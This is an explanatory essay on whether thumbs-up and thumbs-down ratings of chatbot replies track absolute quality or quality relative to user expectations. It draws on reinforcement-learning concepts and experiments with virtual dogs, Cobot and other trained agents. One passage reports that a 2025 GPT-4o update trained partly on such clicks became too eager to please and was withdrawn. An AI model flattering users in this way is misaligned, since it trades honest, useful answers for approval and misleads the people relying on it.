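# Does a thumbs-up on a language model's reply mean "good" or "better than expected"?

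## Chat ratings and the terms needed to analyse them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with each reply, and clicking one sends the developer a rating of that reply. A thumbs-up could mean that the reply was good or that it was better than the user expected. Suppose that two groups of people receive the same mediocre answer. The first group is used to a weak model that usually gets such questions wrong, and most of its members click thumbs-up. The second group is used to a strong model that usually answers them well, and most of its members click thumbs-down. If people rate this way, a click records how a reply compares with what the user expected, and a developer who treats it as a rating of the reply alone will misread it.

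People do judge some learners against what they expected of them. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that volunteers training a virtual dog praised or scolded the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. Whether chatbot users do the same is unsettled. Working out what would follow if they do requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores for its behaviour.

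### The buttons and what developers do with the clicks

The thumbs are one of several ways to rate a reply. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the ChatGPT interface of May 2023, where clicking either thumb opened a window for written comments, with tick boxes based on the idea that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. Users who asked for a second attempt at a reply could rate the new one as better than the first, worse, or the same. A year later, clicking the thumbs-down brought up preset complaint categories, and ChatGPT sometimes asked users to choose between two replies side by side.

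Of the 526 people who answered Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey in May 2023, 76% had clicked a thumb, 63% had rated a second attempt and 29% had written a comment. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through their own networks and a paid survey platform, and they warn that the sample represents neither ChatGPT users in general nor the subset who give feedback. The figures are better evidence that the thumb was the most popular format among engaged early users than they are evidence of how often an ordinary user clicks it.

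Whether a rating format gives users a stated point of comparison matters more here than how popular the format is. Someone who marks a second attempt as "worse" knows to compare it with the first, and someone shown two replies side by side knows to compare them with each other. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no stated comparison, so each user has to supply a standard.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three ways the company has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before a release, it runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version of a model, and looks at the total clicks of each kind along with other measures. After a release, it monitors user feedback for signs of trouble. It has also used the clicks in training, as an additional reward signal for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company withdrew that update within days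 because the model had become too eager to please.

All of these uses assume that users judge replies by the same standard. Suppose the new version in an A/B test gets a thumbs-up on 60% of rated replies and the old version on 55%. The gap is evidence of better replies only if both groups of users applied the same standard. Weekly thumbs-down rates can rise without replies getting worse if users come to expect more over the months. A training set that pools clicks from several versions of a model may contain opposite ratings of equally good replies.

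According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may also train on the entire conversation around a rated reply, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user rates a reply from Claude, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID before use, and may use it to analyse its services, do research, study user behaviour and train models. So a developer can often see what the user asked and the model's earlier replies. The record doesn't include what the user expected before reading the reply, unless the user wrote it down.

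### Policy, reward, value and advantage

Take the simplest exchange there is. A prompt (the user's message) arrives, the model gives one reply, and the exchange ends.

The model's **policy** assigns a probability to every possible reply to each prompt. The model draws its replies at random according to these probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A **reward** is a number that the model is trained to maximise. It follows a fixed rule, so the same reply to the same prompt gets the same reward whichever version of the model wrote it. The **value** of a prompt is the average reward of the model's replies to it, weighted by their probabilities. The **advantage** of a reply is its reward minus the prompt's value.

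In symbols, write x for the prompt, y for a reply, π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives y in answer to x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Then:

V(x) = the sum, over all possible replies y, of π(y | x) × r(x, y)

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

The advantage A depends on the policy π through the value V, but the reward does not depend on π. Retraining the model changes π, so it can change a reply's advantage even if the reply and its reward stay the same.

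The usual definitions are more general, because in most reinforcement learning an action also affects what happens next. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines the advantage as Q − V. Q is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards, and V is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from now on. When nothing follows the action, Q is just the reward for that action, and the definition reduces to the short formula above.

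The standard way of training language models on human ratings has this one-step form. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and the reply does not influence which prompt comes next. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) recounts that research on machine translation framed learning from users' ratings in the same way before today's chatbots. In that research, the program observes a context, chooses an action (a whole translated sentence) and receives a reward.

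A language model writes its reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and each token can be treated as a separate action. But some training methods assign the same advantage to every token in a reply, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that this amounts to treating the whole reply as a single action. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down fits the single-action view well, since it doesn't single out any word.

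The one-step case leaves out the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question may look like a poor reply but lead to an excellent one two turns later, and the question can't get credit for that if the episode ends after one reply. Lambert notes that one can model several turns as a longer episode. But the puzzle about the mediocre reply already arises with one turn, so the one-step case is enough to state it.

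A **baseline** is the quantity subtracted from a score to turn it into a comparison. The advantage uses the model's own average score on the prompt as its baseline. Subtracting 5 from every score on a ten-point scale would also give positive numbers for some replies and negative ones for others, but those numbers would stay the same when the model changed.

### One prompt, three replies, two versions of a model

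Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, A, B and C, with qualities of 2, 5 and 9. Quality means how good a reply is by a standard that does not change when the model changes, and in this example the reward equals the quality. An earlier version of the model mostly gives A, while a later version, after more training, mostly gives C.

| Reply | Quality | Probability (earlier) | Advantage (earlier) | Probability (later) | Advantage (later) |
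|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.1 | −5.1 |
| B | 5 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| C | 9 | 0.1 | +5.7 | 0.6 | +1.9 |

The average quality of a reply is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.3 for the earlier version and 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.1 for the later one. Reply B has quality 5 in both, so its advantage is 5 − 3.3 = +1.7 under the earlier version and 5 − 7.1 = −2.1 under the later one. A user who clicks according to advantage will like B, the mediocre reply of the opening puzzle, when it comes from the earlier version and dislike it when it comes from the later one.

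Only the middle reply can make this switch, because the best of the three can never fall below the average and the worst can never rise above it, whatever the probabilities. B switches when the model's average passes 5. If the developer moved the probabilities in a straight line from the earlier set to the later one, that would happen a little before the halfway point. MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar example with a worst, a middle and a best action. In it, feedback that follows the advantage rewards the middle action while the learner nearly always picks the worst, and punishes it once the learner nearly always picks the best.

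C's advantage stays positive but drops from +5.7 to +1.9. Feedback of this kind gets weaker as the learner gets more things right, so C's advantage would approach zero if the model came to give C almost every time, even though C would still be the best reply available.

The advantages of a model's own replies also average to zero when each is weighted by the probability of its reply. This is true of the earlier version, the later version and any other policy, because differences from an average always average to zero. In the example, the model's average quality more than doubles, but its average advantage stays at zero. Thumbs would still show some of the improvement, because a thumb records only the sign of the advantage and not its size. Replies with a positive advantage make up 30% of the earlier version's replies (B and C) and 60% of the later version's (C alone).

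This arithmetic uses the model's true probabilities, which users cannot see. MacGlashan and colleagues make the same point about people who train an agent. These trainers would have to look inside the learner to give feedback equal to the advantage, so in practice they estimate its policy from its behaviour. A chat user can at best form an *expectation*, the quality they anticipate from this model on this kind of prompt before reading the reply. The expectation may be out of date. Someone who switched from the earlier version to the later one yesterday, and still expects about 3.3, will find B better than expected even though it is a poor reply for the later version.

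### Three readings of a click

A developer who receives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down can read it in three ways.

- As an **optimality label**, the click is evidence that the reply was, or was not, the right one to give.
- As a **reward**, the click is a number produced by a fixed rule, and the model should collect as much of it as possible.
- As an **advantage**, the click tells the developer how much better or worse the reply was than what the current model gives on average for that prompt.

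Zhang and colleagues call a model of human feedback policy-dependent if the feedback can change with the learner's current policy, and policy-independent if it can't. Reading a rating as a label or a reward is policy-independent, while reading it as an advantage is policy-dependent. People who discuss ratings informally tend to assume a policy-independent reading without arguing for it. OpenAI, for instance, observes that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But if users click according to advantage, a thumbs-down on B from the later version may mean only that the model normally does better.

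Suppose users of the earlier version give reply B a thumbs-up and users of the later version give it a thumbs-down. A developer who treats clicks as optimality labels has to conclude that one group was wrong, presumably the first, since C was the right reply all along. On the reward reading, B is worth 5 both times, and a user with only two buttons needs a fixed cut-off. Both groups should have clicked thumbs-up if the cut-off was 4 and thumbs-down if it was 6, so a split looks like noise or a change in taste. On the advantage reading, both groups clicked correctly, and their ratings differ because the model improved between versions.

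Clicks on A and C would not have revealed the disagreement. Both groups give A a thumbs-down and C a thumbs-up on all three readings, provided the cut-off for the reward lies between 2 and 9.

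## Evidence that human trainers judge a learner against its recent behaviour

To tell the three readings apart, we need to see how people judge the same middling action from learners with different histories, such as reply B from the earlier and later versions of the model. MacGlashan and colleagues built their experiment around such an action, using a virtual dog instead of a chatbot.

### The dog-training experiment

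Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, were asked to train the dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without walking on the green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green squares.

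After every step, participants used a slider to reward or punish the dog. The labels included praise and treats on one side, and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other. The slider started in the middle each time, at "do nothing", and the researchers converted the responses to numbers from −50 to +50.

Every dog made the trip three times, behaving according to its label on the first two trips and taking the alright route on the third. The researchers had scripted the trips in advance, so the feedback did not affect what the dog did. All participants therefore saw the same first step on the third trip, and the groups differed only in what they knew about the dog. Their feedback on that step was as follows.

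| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The last column shows Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether the responses in a group tend to fall on one side of zero. A Kruskal-Wallis test comparing all three groups also found a difference (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the formerly bad dog got more favourable feedback than either of the others (p < 0.01 for both, after a correction for multiple tests). Feedback for the alright and good dogs did not differ reliably.

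Participants gave the three dogs different feedback for the step. If they had judged the step by its absolute quality, they would have given all three about the same feedback, so feedback in this task was policy-dependent.

The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that people praised the formerly bad dog. The claim of praise rests on a one-sided test for positive feedback, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. Responses to that dog were also split. Half were around +24 or higher, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or lower to give a mean of +9.8.

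MacGlashan and colleagues do not state the number of participants in either the conference paper or the preprint, but the statistics in the table give a rough estimate. For a simple test of a mean, Z is about the mean divided by the standard deviation, times the square root of the number of people. This gives about 15 people for the bad dog, 18 for the alright dog and 20 for the good dog. The signed-rank test is not a test of the mean, so these figures could be off by several people per group, but the study probably had dozens of participants rather than hundreds.

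The study also doesn't show whether participants were reacting to the dog's behaviour or to the researchers' description of it. They had watched the dog make two trips, but they had also heard the researchers call it bad, alright or good. The label alone might have made people lenient towards a "bad" dog.

### Does the feedback follow the advantage?

Researchers often describe the finding in stronger terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), for example, builds on the idea that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, meaning that a single response may be too high or too low but the errors cancel out on average. The dog experiment can test that claim, because it implies a definite prediction for each of the three dogs.

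We can work out the predictions by treating each route as a single action and giving the bad, alright and good routes the qualities 2, 5 and 9, as with the three replies earlier. A dog that always takes the same route has an average equal to that route's quality, so the advantage of the alright route is 5 − 2 = +3 for the formerly bad dog, 5 − 5 = 0 for the dog that was alright all along, and 5 − 9 = −4 for the formerly good dog. Other numbers would change the sizes of these advantages but not their signs or order, as long as the alright route's quality lies between the other two.

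The feedback has the predicted sign for the formerly bad dog and the formerly good dog. The unchanged dog should have received about zero, but its mean was the harshest of the three (−18.3) and the most clearly different from zero. MacGlashan and colleagues predicted only that the formerly bad dog would get more positive feedback than the others, and the results support that.

Participants had little reason to overestimate the alright dog, since they had just watched it take the detour twice and the researchers had told them it was only alright. If they had still thought it sometimes took the shortest route, its average would be above 5 and the detour would have a negative advantage, so the advantage could explain their feedback. But the formerly good dog's average would then be higher still, so it should have received the harshest feedback. It received milder feedback than the alright dog,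 although with groups of this size the 7.5-point gap could easily be chance.

The results fit better if participants judged the dog against the progress they expected. They believed they were training it, and after two rounds of correction they may have expected it to improve. Suppose they expected the bad dog to reach 4 by the third trip, the alright dog to reach 7, and the good dog to stay at 9. Against those baselines, the alright route scores +1, −2 and −4 respectively, which gives the right sign in all three groups. These baselines are forecasts of what the dog should be doing by now, whereas the advantage uses what the dog has been doing.

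The results also fit a mostly fixed standard with some credit for improvement. The instructions asked for the fastest safe route, so someone who judged the dog against them alone would punish the slower detour whatever the dog had done before. Feedback was negative for both the alright dog and the good dog and did not reliably differ between them, so the good dog's decline seems to have brought no extra punishment. Only the formerly bad dog was not punished on average, perhaps because people were pleased that it had stopped walking on the green squares.

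Participants may also have been reacting to their own earlier feedback. Those with the alright dog had already rated the same first step on both earlier trips. If they had mildly scolded the dog for that step and it did the same thing again, they may have decided to scold harder. Ratings from the first two trips could show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the ratings of the first step on the third trip.

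In all of these accounts, the dog's history affected the feedback. They differ on the baseline, and the experiment has too few conditions to distinguish them. The experiment also seems to have no published replication, successful or failed. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field four years later, they based their description of policy-dependent feedback on the original paper.

### Cobot and feedback that dries up

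Before the dog experiment, several research groups had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that policy-dependent feedback would taper in this way, because the advantage of a good action shrinks as the learner adopts it, but they acknowledge that trainers might simply get tired. They designed the dog experiment to provide stronger evidence, since fatigue can make feedback rarer or weaker but wouldn't obviously turn blame into praise.

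One long record of tapering comes from Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people moved between rooms and chatted. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let the program start conversations and learn from its audience, as they describe in *Cobot*. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, commenting on the mood of the room, starting a "roll call" (a word game in which users sign up to a statement) or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command, and it also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker feedback.

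Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. It received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, so about 5% of its actions drew any feedback. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times.

Cobot's average reward fell, although average reward usually rises when a program is learning from rewards. The total amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike, also fell, so punishments had not simply replaced rewards.

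Yet Cobot had learned what its most dedicated trainers wanted. It kept a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred remarks about the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice among the nine actions. When either user was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences.

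Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling reward. Users' tastes may have changed, since LambdaMOO users prized novelty and a feature that delighted them at first could later annoy them. Satisfied users may also have stopped responding. For this second explanation, they cite Users M and S, who both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot was doing more of what they had asked for.

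Isbell and colleagues interpret the silence of satisfied users as a sign that they were content with Cobot and felt no need to punish even an occasional mistake, though they do not report how often users let a lapse pass. If this interpretation is right, these users had stopped teaching and were no longer comparing each action with Cobot's average. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would also stop praising Cobot's usual action, but would still punish a rare lapse severely. For example, suppose User M values a roll call at 9 and any other action at 2, and Cobot chooses roll calls 99% of the time. The average is then 8.93, so a roll call has an advantage of only +0.07, while any other action has an advantage of −6.93.

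Another difficulty is that changing tastes can look like policy-dependent feedback. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report that one user, whom they call User O, especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Similarly, if a program learns to make a popular joke and then makes it constantly, its ratings will go from good to bad because the joke has become less enjoyable, whoever tells it. The ratings would also fall if users judged the program against its usual behaviour. User O's ratings could follow a fixed rule that takes into account what has just happened in the room.

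### Is tapering just fatigue?

Users may have given Cobot less feedback over time because they were tired or disappointed, rather than satisfied. Isbell and colleagues note that people quickly lose interest in training if it has no clear effect, and for most users the policy that Cobot learned stayed close to random choice. Some of the overall decline could therefore come from disappointment. That is a less likely reason for Users M and S to cut back, since Cobot did learn their preferences, but they may have grown tired of giving feedback, which User M had done hundreds of times.

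Fatigue is a poor explanation of the dog results. Participants rated only three short trips, and everyone had finished two by the crucial step. The slider also started at zero, so anyone too tired to make an effort would have left it there, but the group with the unchanged dog moved it furthest from zero on average.

Trainers don't always give less feedback over time, either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The trainers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1 while the robot tried out actions in a virtual kitchen. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session, and for many trainers it was close to 1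 or above by the third quarter.

In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. The robot's learning algorithm tends to show its progress in jumps, after a failure and a restart, so trainers could not immediately see the effect of a reward. They could also attach a reward to a particular object, such as the bowl, but the algorithm treated this like any other reward. Many people tried these object-specific rewards early on and then stopped.

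Several differences could explain why feedback rose for Sophie and fell for Cobot. Sophie's trainers played one game each, earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well the robot did, and stopped when they thought it had learned enough. Cobot's users had no such incentive and shared the LambdaMOO chat room with it for months, so they had much more time to stop giving feedback once they were satisfied. The Sophie results show that feedback can rise while people are still teaching, despite any fatigue or shrinking advantage, but not that it would have stayed high after the robot had mastered the task.

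A drop in feedback is hard to interpret because trainers mean different things by silence. Zhang and colleagues report that Loftin and others found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mainly punish, and some hardly respond at all. Zhang and colleagues also report that Cederborg and others changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them that the learner would take it as approval or as disapproval. Without knowing a trainer's habits and instructions, we can't tell whether a silent trainer is pleased, is tired or never comments on mistakes.

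### Feedback as communication

Trainers may also choose their feedback for its effect on the learner, so it might not simply reflect how good they thought the action was.

The trainers in Sophie's kitchen clearly did more than rate the robot's last action. The instructions described their messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 gave rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues reason that these rewards couldn't be praise for anything the robot had done, so they must have been hints about what to pick up next. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive, and most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Some said they believed the robot would learn better from encouragement. A developer who treated all these rewards as judgments of past actions would misinterpret many of them.

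*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested two accounts of what teachers intend when they reward or punish a learner. If teachers use feedback as *reinforcement*, they set up rewards so that a learner who maximizes them will end up behaving correctly. If they use it as *communication*, they expect the learner to work out from each reward or punishment which actions are right.

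The two accounts differ when a learner can go round in circles. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for each step along a path towards the house. A dog that understands the biscuits as a message learns to walk to the house, but one that only wants biscuits does better to walk forward, go back and walk forward again, without ever going inside. If a biscuit is worth +10 and a scolding for turning back is worth -5, each round trip gives the dog a net reward of +5. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. Teachers designing incentives would avoid such cycles or remove them once the dog began to exploit them, while teachers sending messages would have no reason to.

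They ran three sets of experiments with virtual dogs. In the first, people gave feedback on individual actions. In the second, they taught a dog programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught learning programs, some of which treated feedback as a reward to maximise and some as a message. In all three, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had reached the same conclusion from two experiments, but the later paper reuses some of that data, so the two are not independent confirmations.

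People who are punished seem to think about punishment in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*).

These results count against treating human feedback as a reward to maximise, and they also create a problem for the claim that people give exact advantages. Suppose that, given how the dog currently behaves, standing at the gate has a value of 1 and standing nearer the house has a value of 2. If walking earns nothing in itself and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the advantage of a step is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one. A step towards the house then earns 2 − 1 = +1, and a step back earns 1 − 2 = −1. The round trip adds up to zero, whatever the two values are. An owner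 who gave exact advantages for a dog with settled habits could therefore never create a positive reward cycle. Such a cycle could easily arise if the owner followed the advantage only loosely and praised more strongly than they scolded.

The communication account does not by itself explain why a learner's history matters. Ho and colleagues model a learner that treats feedback as a message about whether its action matches the behaviour the teacher wants. That message does not depend on the learner's past behaviour, so it is a version of the optimality label. If the participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment had been sending only that message, they would have punished the detour in all three groups, because the dog was supposed to take the shortest safe route.

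But participants may have used feedback to teach the dog as well as to judge its action. Praise for the formerly bad dog may have meant "better, keep going", and a scolding for the unchanged dog may have meant "this is still not what I asked for". MacGlashan and colleagues note that professional animal trainers learn to do this deliberately. They reward a flawed action while it is an improvement, and punish it once the animal can do better. Participants who had the same idea could have thought the detour equally good in all three groups and still responded differently, because the dogs needed different feedback to improve. This explanation applies only to people who are trying to teach, and a chatbot user may not be.

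## What a chat user may be comparing a reply with

Most people use a chatbot to get an answer, and few think of themselves as training it. The standard they apply when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down could have several sources.

### Five possible standards

The most obvious standard is what the task needs. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works, and the result doesn't depend on which model wrote it or how well that model usually does.

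A regular user could instead compare the reply with the model's usual replies to such requests. A formula that works after a small fix would then please a user who is used to getting wrong formulas from the model but disappoint one who is used to getting correct ones.

Advertising can set the standard too. If a company announces that its new model writes code like an expert, people may judge the model's first replies against that claim.

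Other users will compare the reply with another model's. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they do when a conversation goes wrong, and several said they move to another model. One participant switches between models because one of them will probably solve the problem. Someone who does this may see two models' answers to the same prompt and can easily rate one against the other.

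Users can also compare a reply with earlier ones in the same conversation. Ten of the 16 interviewees complained that chatbots lose track of the context as a conversation goes on. A reply that ignores an instruction looks worse if the previous reply followed it. A user may also give a passable third attempt a thumbs-up out of relief if the first two failed.

The table below applies each standard to reply B, the middling reply with a quality of 5. The 3.3 is the average quality of replies from the model's earlier version, and the other levels are invented.

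| What the user compares B with | Level | B minus level | What would change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | 6 | −1 | A more or less demanding task |
| The model's usual replies | 3.3 | +1.7 | Retraining the model |
| The model's advertised ability | 8 | −3 | New advertising |
| A rival model's reply | 7 | −2 | A new version of the rival |
| The previous reply in the conversation | 2 | +3 | A better or worse previous reply |

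A user's rating measures absolute quality only if they compare the reply with what the task requires, because retraining the model doesn't change those requirements. To measure the reply's advantage, the user has to compare it with the model's usual replies, and the result is exact only if they have the right average for that prompt.

If a user gives a thumbs-up because a reply beats a rival model's, it means neither "good" nor "better than expected" from this model. Retraining the model doesn't change the rival, so the feedback on a given reply doesn't depend on the model's current policy. But if the rival improves, a thumbs-up can become a thumbs-down even though the developer has changed nothing. Similarly, if users compare replies with the company's advertising, their ratings would shift whenever the company changed its claims. The previous reply in a conversation came from the model's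 current policy, but it was a single reply to a different message, so it doesn't show how well the model does on average on this one.

Some interviewees also compared the chatbot with a person. One told Sharma and colleagues that the chatbot sometimes agrees with mistakes that a person would challenge. Like the needs of the task, this standard stays the same when a new version of the model is released, since the release doesn't change how people behave.

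### Contrast and assimilation

Advertising, word of mouth and past replies can all shape a user's expectation. A high expectation can lower the rating by making the same reply look worse (a contrast effect) or raise it by making the reply look better (an assimilation effect).

Contrast is a familiar idea in consumer research. In Richard Oliver's 1980 expectation-disconfirmation theory, a customer's satisfaction depends partly on whether a product turns out better or worse than expected. A plain hotel room may please someone who expected a hostel and annoy someone who expected a suite. Oliver also proposed that high expectations raise satisfaction somewhat on their own, so his theory does not imply that they always lead to lower ratings.

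Assimilation is more likely when a reply is hard to judge. A user who can't tell whether a contract summary is accurate may judge it by what they already think of the model. If they think highly of the model, they will probably think highly of the summary too.

### A simple model of a click

One formula can represent both effects. It is a new illustration with no source in the research literature, and nobody has tested it on real clicks:

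click score = quality − [k × expectation + (1 − k) × fixed standard]

A positive score produces a thumbs-up and a negative score a thumbs-down. The fixed standard is the level of quality that the user thinks the task needs. The **expectation weight**, k, is how much the user judges the reply against expectation rather than the fixed standard. At k = 0 the user compares the reply only with the fixed standard, and at k = 1 only with the expectation. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two, and values below 0 represent assimilation.

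Suppose that the fixed standard is 6 and that regular users expect exactly the model's average, which is 3.3 for the earlier version and 7.1 for the later one. Reply B, with its quality of 5, then gets these scores:

| k | Score from users of the earlier version | Score from users of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −1.55 |
| 1 | +1.7 | −2.1 |

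At k = 1 the scores equal the advantages, because the expectation equals the model's average. At k = −0.25, users of the earlier version judge B against −0.25 × 3.3 + 1.25 × 6 = 6.675, and users of the later version judge it against −0.25 × 7.1 + 1.25 × 6 = 5.725. Users of the better model therefore judge the same reply less harshly.

Rearranging the formula separates the effect of the expectation from everything else:

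click score = (quality − fixed standard) + k × (fixed standard − expectation)

For B, this gives −1 + 2.7k with the earlier version and −1 − 1.1k with the later one. Users of the earlier version will click thumbs-up only if k is above about 0.37. At k = 0.2, both groups would click thumbs-down, so a developer could not conclude from this agreement that users ignore their expectations.

The gap between the two groups' scores is k × (7.1 − 3.3), or 3.8k, for any reply and any fixed standard that the groups share. If their standards differ, the gap gives a misleading estimate of k. Suppose k = 0, but users of the later version have moved on to harder work and now need a quality of 8. Their score for B falls from −1 to −3. Someone who assumed that the fixed standard was still 6 would attribute this 2-point drop to expectation and estimate k at 2 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.5.

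### Replies that get no click

Users leave most replies unrated, so the model of their ratings also needs thresholds. Suppose a user clicks thumbs-up only for a score above +2 and thumbs-down only for a score below −2. Replies close to the user's standard then get no click.

| Reply | k = 0, earlier version | k = 0, later version | k = 1, earlier version | k = 1, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
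| A (quality 2) | −4, thumbs-down | −4, thumbs-down | −1.3, no click | −5.1, thumbs-down |
| B (quality 5) | −1, no click | −1, no click | +1.7, no click | −2.1, thumbs-down |
| C (quality 9) | +3, thumbs-up | +3, thumbs-up | +5.7, thumbs-up | +1.9, no click |

The earlier version gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the later version with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At k = 0, the earlier version gets a thumbs-up on 10% of its replies and a thumbs-down on 70%. For the later version, the figures are 60% and 10%, so the clicks correctly show that it is better.

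At k = 1, the worse model gets better feedback. The earlier version gets a thumbs-up on 10% of its replies and no thumbs-down, while the later version gets no thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on 40%. This reversal depends on the thresholds, however. If users click at ±1.5 instead of ±2, the earlier version gets a thumbs-up on 30% of its replies and still no thumbs-down, while the later version gets a thumbs-up on 60% and a thumbs-down on 40%.

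The wording of a request for feedback can probably move these thresholds. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had university students train a program to play Tetris, using one key for reward and another for punishment. In the first experiment, the researchers asked students to press a key if the program had made a good or a bad move. In the second, they asked students to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the program, and students gave feedback less often. The two experiments involved different students, so the comparison is only rough.

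A person's threshold for praise can also differ from their threshold for blame. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in recorded games of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and on average they stayed silent 30% of the time. They first rated games without any guidance about silence. The researchers then told half of them that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake. They were to mark a move as bad whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and as correct only when they were sure it was the best move. The other half got the opposite instructions, which were to mark any reasonable move as correct and only serious mistakes as bad.

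Cederborg and colleagues then used the ratings to guide a learning program and measured its average score over 1,000 games. On the harder of two boards, the program scored 354 without ratings, 413 with the unguided ratings, 410 with ratings from volunteers who approved freely, and 371 with ratings from volunteers who approved sparingly. The order was the same on the other board, with smaller gaps. Only 13 volunteers followed each set of special instructions, so the sizes of the gaps may differ for other people. But the experiment shows that asking people to withhold praise can change how much their ratings help a program learn.

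### How a program can learn what silence means

A user who praises good replies and ignores bad ones is silent for a different reason from a user who only complains. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm designed around this difference, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL). It was tested with a virtual dog that had to chase away rats. A rat appeared at one of 12 places around the edge of the screen, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Each run was a complete episode, like a single chat reply in the one-step case.

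SABL describes a trainer with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the trainer misjudges whether a move was right. The other two are probabilities of silence: μ+ after a move that the trainer thinks was right, and μ− after a move that the trainer thinks was wrong. They give the following probabilities:

P(silence after a right move) = (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ−

P(silence after a wrong move) = ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ−

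A trainer who rewards 90% of the moves they think are right but punishes only 10% of those they think are wrong has μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. With an error rate of 0.1, close to the 0.085 that Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers, this trainer is silent after 18% of right moves and 82% of wrong ones. If the dog runs left and all four directions were equally likely to be right, silence lowers the probability that left was right from 25% to about 7%. If the trainer instead rewards 10% and punishes 90%, silence raises that probability to about 60%. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence leaves it at 25%.

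Someone has to enter these habits into SABL as values of μ+ and μ− before training starts, and a program with the wrong values can take criticism for approval. Loftin and colleagues therefore built an extension, I-SABL, that estimates the habits during training. Explicit rewards and punishments soon make the right direction clear for some of the rat's positions. For those positions, the program can compare how often the trainer was silent after right moves and after wrong ones, and use the result to interpret silence elsewhere. It starts by treating every combination of μ+ and μ− as equally likely, then alternates between updating its estimates of the habits and of the right moves until the estimated moves stop changing.

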